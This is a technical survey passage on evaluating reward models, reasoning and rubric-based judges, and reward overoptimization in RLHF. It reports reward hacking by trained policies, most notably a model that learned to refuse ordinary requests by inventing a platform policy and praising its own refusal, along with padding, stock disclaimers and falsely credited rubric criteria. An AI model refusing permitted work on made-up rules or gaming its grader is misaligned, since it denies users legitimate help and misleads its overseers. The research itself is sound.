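Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes N answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

The link between RewardBench 2 scores and policy performance was much weaker when 17 of the reward models were used to train a policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies, averaging around 60. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built from a different model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The team therefore recommends following the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than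 using the model itself.

Other studies found weak or negative links between reward model scores and policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used each of 13 reward models to train four small policies. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. However, another reward model served as the ground truth. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than other benchmarks do.

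### Judging stories with and without reasoning

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of generative judge on creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They used LitBench, a set of pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as the better one.

1. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to predict which story had more votes. This answer-only model became the reference evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
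2. The reference evaluator labelled another 21,800 or so pairs of stories written by people. On these labels, the team trained judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement.
3. Each judge then trained a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the pair was not used.
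4. Every ten steps, the team saved some of the policy's stories. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages and runs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, but training with the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far the best checkpoint trained with an answer-only judge led the best one trained with a reasoning judge.

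| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge (95% interval) | Comparisons won at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

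Five of the eight leads are clearly above zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

The same pattern appeared between two checkpoints of a single reasoning judge. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy.

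Raychev and colleagues caution that the experiment cannot show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned. The reference evaluator is itself a model, trained on Reddit votes, and no person read the policies' stories. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that did better, and may have similar preferences. The intervals do not include variation between training runs.

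As a check, the team had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of them (52.5%), but the interval, from 42% to 63%, is too wide to show which side was better. There is also reason to doubt that readers would like the winning stories, because when the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint began with the same line.

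### A reasoning judge that seemed to win

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result in March 2026. They trained small judges on grades from a reference evaluator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and then used those judges to train policies. The reference evaluator's scores for the policies eventually collapsed with answer-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters, but rose to a very high level with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion. On fixed data, the 14B answer-only judge had agreed with the reference evaluator slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge had (0.88 against 0.86 after correction for chance), so accuracy again did not predict which judge would train the better-scoring policy.

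When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It made up a platform policy that banned the request, then added a note saying that the refusal was correct. More than 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

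The team first trained the reasoning judges in this study to imitate the reference evaluator's reasoning. When the team used only reinforcement learning to train the judges, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies' reference scores collapsed as they had with answer-only judges. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Imitation may have brought the judges' preferences closer to the reference evaluator's, including its tendency to overrate confident refusals.

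### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

A fixed test measures a judge on answers collected earlier, but training changes which answers the judge has to score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flattering note about its own quality, and the judge scores such answers 1 point too high. Even if every one of them causes an error, the judge's test accuracy falls by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But training to the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of such answers by about 22,000, so if all answers are otherwise equally good, their share rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

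Best-of-N sampling limits this effect because the policy does not change. The judge can pick a bad answer only if the policy happens to generate one in its 16 attempts. This may be why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

Errors also differ in how much they affect training. In a simplified model of policy training, Shang and colleagues show that the push towards an answer is

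probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A reward model's error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect in a short training run. An error that keeps a bad answer's score below the average is also mostly harmless, because training still pushes the policy away from that answer.

Some errors in a judge's scores help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer worth 1 point 1% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.8 points 20% of the time, and bad ones worth −1 point otherwise. Its average reward is −0.62. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which gives 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. A judge that wrongly scored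 the mediocre answer at −1 would do worse on a benchmark but get the policy to the excellent answer sooner.

The team used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking no longer counts as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

In online DPO, the judge's verdicts also determine which pairs the policy learns from. Because Raychev and colleagues discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, two equally accurate judges can produce different training data. Developers can look for such problems by briefly training a policy with each candidate judge and having people compare the resulting policies' answers. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but it tests the judge on the kind of answers it will score.

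### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's written reasoning can show when a correct verdict rests on a surface feature. Lai and colleagues give the example of someone who froze during a presentation. One reply is kind and practical, and the other is a cold lecture on anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the kind reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points.

Two reasoning judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When each judge was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy trained with Qwen3 kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. Gemini 3 Pro had checked the judges' explanations against reference explanations. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, it classified 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts as resting on the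 wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3's.

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can increase how often it reaches them for the wrong reasons. Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align rewards the judge only if the verdict is correct and another model finds that the explanation identifies the decisive difference. With this reward, accuracy rose to 76.3% and the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%.

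The R-Align judges also trained better policies. The policy started with an average score of 53.9 on eight benchmarks and reached 59.1 with the untrained 14B judge, 59.4 with the 14B judge rewarded only for its verdicts, and 61.7 with the 14B R-Align judge. With 8B judges, the scores were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7. Most of the gain came from general chat, and the policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge got worse at following precise instructions, falling from 32.0 to 26.9.

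Across the judges tested, verdict accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts that were correct for the right reasons correlated with that score at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only about seven judges, so a single collapsed policy could strongly affect them.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, drawing on human reviews for only one of the three benchmarks. The new measure therefore partly rewards reasoning like Gemini's, and Gemini 3 Pro comes first on two of the benchmarks. The check also covers only what a judge writes, which may not be what determined its verdict. A more direct test is to edit a response's style, as Chen and colleagues did, and see whether the verdict changes, for example after adding bullet points to the cold lecture.

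## Rewarding answers against written criteria

A judge may prefer a kind reply because of its bullet points, a standard nobody gave it. A rubric sets the standards in advance, replacing the broad question of whether an answer is good with many narrow ones, such as whether it states the right dose. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing.

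### From criteria to a score

In most of this work, each prompt has its own rubric. Experts can write it, as doctors did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria. For training, a language model usually writes the criteria, often working from a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

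One of these questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents (mEq) over the four hours are worth 5 points each. Four other criteria, such as explaining why the first dose is only partial, are worth 2 to 4 points each. The last criterion has a weight of −1 and applies to answers that don't mention the danger of overcorrection.

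The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then marks each criterion as met or not met. A program can mark simple criteria such as a word limit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks like this, ignoring the minus sign on negative weights:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

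Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights of 5 and 3, and a fault with a weight of −2. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 7/10. If it had committed the fault, it would get 5/10.

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for serious failures. In the bicarbonate question, the formula gives 780 mEq for a full correction, which is five times the recommended dose. An answer that calculated this correctly from the patient's figures and then recommended giving all of it would still earn at least 8 of the 23 points.

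Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. But a single grade doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

### How much rubrics improve training

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, their best rubric reward produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

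| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grade without a rubric, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than grading with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

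Rubric training also has some advantage on HealthBench, because the benchmark scores answers against rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which are a more independent test.

In the same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried rubrics on everyday requests, building checklists for 130,000 messages people sent to chatbots. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality to each message. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions weighted from 0 to 100.

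The same large model graded two answers to each message 25 times on every question, and programs also checked the answers where possible. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and used them to train Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with DPO. The first three benchmarks in the table test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two cover general requests.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
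|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they used the same judge and nearly the same prompt. Adding the checklist turned losses on every benchmark into gains. The comparison with reward models is less one-sided than the title suggests, since Skywork did better on both general benchmarks. The checklist scores were much less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench, but training on them produced a policy that followed instructions better.

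In early trials, some policies learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and without padding. Grading was slow, taking 92 hours on eight H100 chips and costing about $1,500 at $2 per chip-hour. Sampling each grade five times instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours but made the results less consistent on difficult instructions.

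### When the judge marks criteria wrongly

A policy can raise its rubric reward without improving if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on medical and scientific questions, varying only the judge within each field. They compared the judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both.

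Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the judge credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

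By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, almost two thirds of the policy's new credits were for things the panel did not find in the answers. This share probably rose partly because the policy ran out of real improvements to make. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points.

The policy trained with the weak judge raised its HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the reward from that judge kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

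The team had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three recurring errors, which a judge could make with the bicarbonate rubric as follows:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The answer gives the 150 mEq dose but not the four-hour period, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The answer recommends a partial dose, and the judge credits it with explaining why.
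- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The answer mentions some risk of treatment, and the judge accepts this as the risk of overcorrection.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the different kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of error less often. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first kind of error.

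The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The three panel models and the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored between 79 and 81, while the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results confirm that the weak judge is worse, but they give no reason to trust the panel over the strong judge where those two disagree, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own mistakes.

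*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task in which a program can score every answer exactly. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded checkers and tracked the exact score throughout. Training with one overly lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact score in every replication, and the difference was significant in most. The policy exploited a second, differently built lenient checker even more. GPT-4o-mini also errs towards leniency. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

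### When the criteria leave something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel's three models compare the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

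| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

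Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focus much more on what to include than on what to avoid. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, though it is easy to list facts it should contain.

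The policy changed as expected under this explanation. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can meet such criteria by adding stock text, without reasoning about safety. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

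The evidence for this cause is correlational. When the team tracked answers to the same prompts during training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). Their share of false claims was no higher, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. But answer length and rubric scores both rise during training, and would correlate even if neither caused the other. Nobody has repeated the training with a more balanced rubric to see whether quality holds up, and the team ran each configuration only once.

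Overall quality fell less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. The paper connects this with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. But the policy did not train on those criteria, and the judges who rated overall quality did not see them. A more likely reason is that answers to these prompts lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

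The judging without a rubric also used criteria. The panel was instructed to consider five qualities, including conciseness, to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. So the result shows that the training rubric conflicts with another reasonable description of quality that penalises the trained policy's habits. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers.

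### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking for false credits takes three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

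gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. When the gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires.

The policy can serve as its own standard because it can already satisfy most criteria once it sees them. Before training, the policy's medical answers received an average score of 0.75 from the panel when the policy saw the rubric and 0.25 when it did not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

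Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judges' own rewards peaked at or near the end of training, so they did not show when the panel's score began to fall. For weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping at the peak of the judge's reward would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

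The signal measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the end, so developers following the signal would have continued training. But the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model.

### Penalties and hard requirements

Adding criteria that penalise faults might correct the imbalance, but the results so far are discouraging. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.2 on HealthBench when trained with negative criteria and 66.2 when trained without them. They attribute the lower score to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria, so they kept only positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues took their training rubrics from this collection, which may partly explain why so little of the weight goes to avoiding faults.

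Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 37.2% whether or not the rubric included common pitfalls. They suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. This result does not rule out a benefit from negative criteria. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own scoring is on criteria that reward including something, so a penalty for padding could improve answers and still lower the score.

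Another option is to make some criteria compulsory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. Under that rule, the answer recommending 780 mEq would get 0 instead of 0.35.

They also reduce the chance of judge error. Where possible, one model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. On questions about images, their method beat rewards based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method suits tasks where at least some criteria have definite answers.

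### Updating the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every habit a policy develops. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences it finds into new criteria. If a policy starts to praise its own answers, for example, a comparison could lead to a criterion against doing so.

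Policies trained this way scored higher than those trained on fixed, human-written rubrics or on grades without a rubric. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the gain did not come simply from testing the policies on those criteria. But it was still a gain in a rubric score, and in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a rubric score rose while the panel's overall ratings fell. Also, the model that writes the new criteria can add one against a fault only if it detects the fault.

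*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes detecting an exploit from changing a rubric or using negative criteria. It gives a judge known biases so that researchers can see how a policy learns to exploit them and test whether a detector identifies the exploitation.

### Using disagreement between judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues but varied the judge, which most studies treat as a fixed part of the method. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on which of five models judged the answers.

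Averaging two judges did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced policies that scored 0.296 and 0.338 separately, and 0.307 when the team averaged their grades. The proposed method adds two steps. It first weights each judge by its confidence, where the variance shows how widely the judge spreads its probability over the grades from 1 to 5:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so its confidence is 0.5. The combined grade is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67.

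The second step removes answers on which the judges' scores differ by more than a set share of the scale, which is 30% in medicine. The method gives such an answer the average reward of the others in its group, so the policy learns nothing from it. In the example, the scores differ by 1 point on a scale that spans 4 points, which is 25%, so the answer stays.

| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
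|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disagreements removed | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements removed | 0.364 |

The gain may be partly due to chance. The team chose the 30% threshold using 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, where scores varied erratically with the share of answers removed. Removing 5% raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273. The published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, where the team repeated each run five times, the lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini also served as both a training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, though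 the combined method still came first when a model from another family graded the answers.

Removing disagreements is risky where safety matters, because one judge may have caught a danger that the other missed. The method also doesn't help when both judges reward the same fault, such as excessive length. After training with gpt-oss-120b alone, 97% of the policy's answers hit a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini, a simple length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

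### Criteria and weights from people

Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with human-written rubrics scored about as well as those trained with model-written rubrics based on reference answers (34.8% against 35.9%). Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter more than who words the criteria, and experts may be able to supply it without writing thousands of rubrics.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried this at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into one reusable rubric with four weighted criteria, then checked that a judge using it ranked the rewrites as the experts had. They did this before training so that a faulty rubric could not distort the policy's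 training, but they used the same sample the explanations came from.

The final reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search results. Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, it improved two measures of how well the top three results answered the question by up to 6% and 6.7%. Part of the improvement comes from finer grades, since GRPO needs differences in reward within a group. Scores varied among the eight rewrites of a query in 44% of groups with the combined reward, but in only 6.5% with the pass-or-fail reward. The training questions were about general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rubric captures expert judgement in finance.

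People can also find it hard to say how much each criterion should count, so *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers the weights from their choices between answers. If someone prefers an answer that is one point better on accuracy to one that is one point better on completeness, they must give accuracy the higher weight. Each further choice narrows the range of possible weights. Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a person's choices, which shows that a weighted sum is the wrong model of what they want. The study tried this with 80 raters, using up to eight choices from each, and concluded that the resulting scores still need a separate check against people's judgements.

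## Stopping before the score and human judgement part ways

Overoptimization can happen with any imperfect reward, not only a rubric. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Quality usually improves at first and then declines, while the score keeps rising, so developers need evidence other than the score to decide when to stop training.

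### A small error in a three-answer example

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. A is good and B is mediocre. C is poor and rare, but it cites an invented study that the proxy reward scores as real evidence.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks accurate at first. When the starting policy gives two different answers, they are A and B 92% of the time, and the proxy ranks that pair correctly. Training to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(proxy reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

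| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.004 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.637 | 0.47 |

Most of the early gain comes from replacing B with A, which the proxy correctly scores higher. Once B has gone, the only difference left to exploit is that the proxy scores C 0.02 above A. At β = 0.004, that difference multiplies the odds of C against A by 148. Between the last two rows, the proxy reward rises by 0.013 while true quality falls by 0.31. The proxy ranked 92% of pairs of different answers correctly at the start, but it now ranks nearly all of them wrongly because almost every such pair is A and C.

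Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, has the same problem here. Average quality falls from 0.84 with 4 samples to 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100, because larger samples are more likely to include C.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as this kind of exponential reweighting and shows that it can amplify errors in the reward. Not every error matters, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the proxy misjudges.

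### Scaling laws, with a model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this curve. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured the results with the gold model.

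Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the improvement. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

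Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train longer before quality fell. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels with new ones helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not help. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

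Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random noise in the score does not explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of a high-scoring answer's lead over the average is real. Selecting for the score then improves answers less than the rise in score suggests, but never makes them worse.

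Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was the least prone to decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

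The 2022 experiments left open how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. The limit also rises very slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by less than 30% and the useful KL divergence by about 4.6 units.

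The team tested the effect of dataset size using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form of the curve. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a KL limit when the dataset grows than for setting the initial one. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy.

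### When people judged the answers

In most of these studies, the "gold" standard is another model, whose preferences are correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how closely a proxy matches that model. They do not cover cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Two projects used human judges. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the summaries it scored higher less. Optimising for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap, produced the same pattern, but quality peaked sooner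 and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50% of pairs from the models trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

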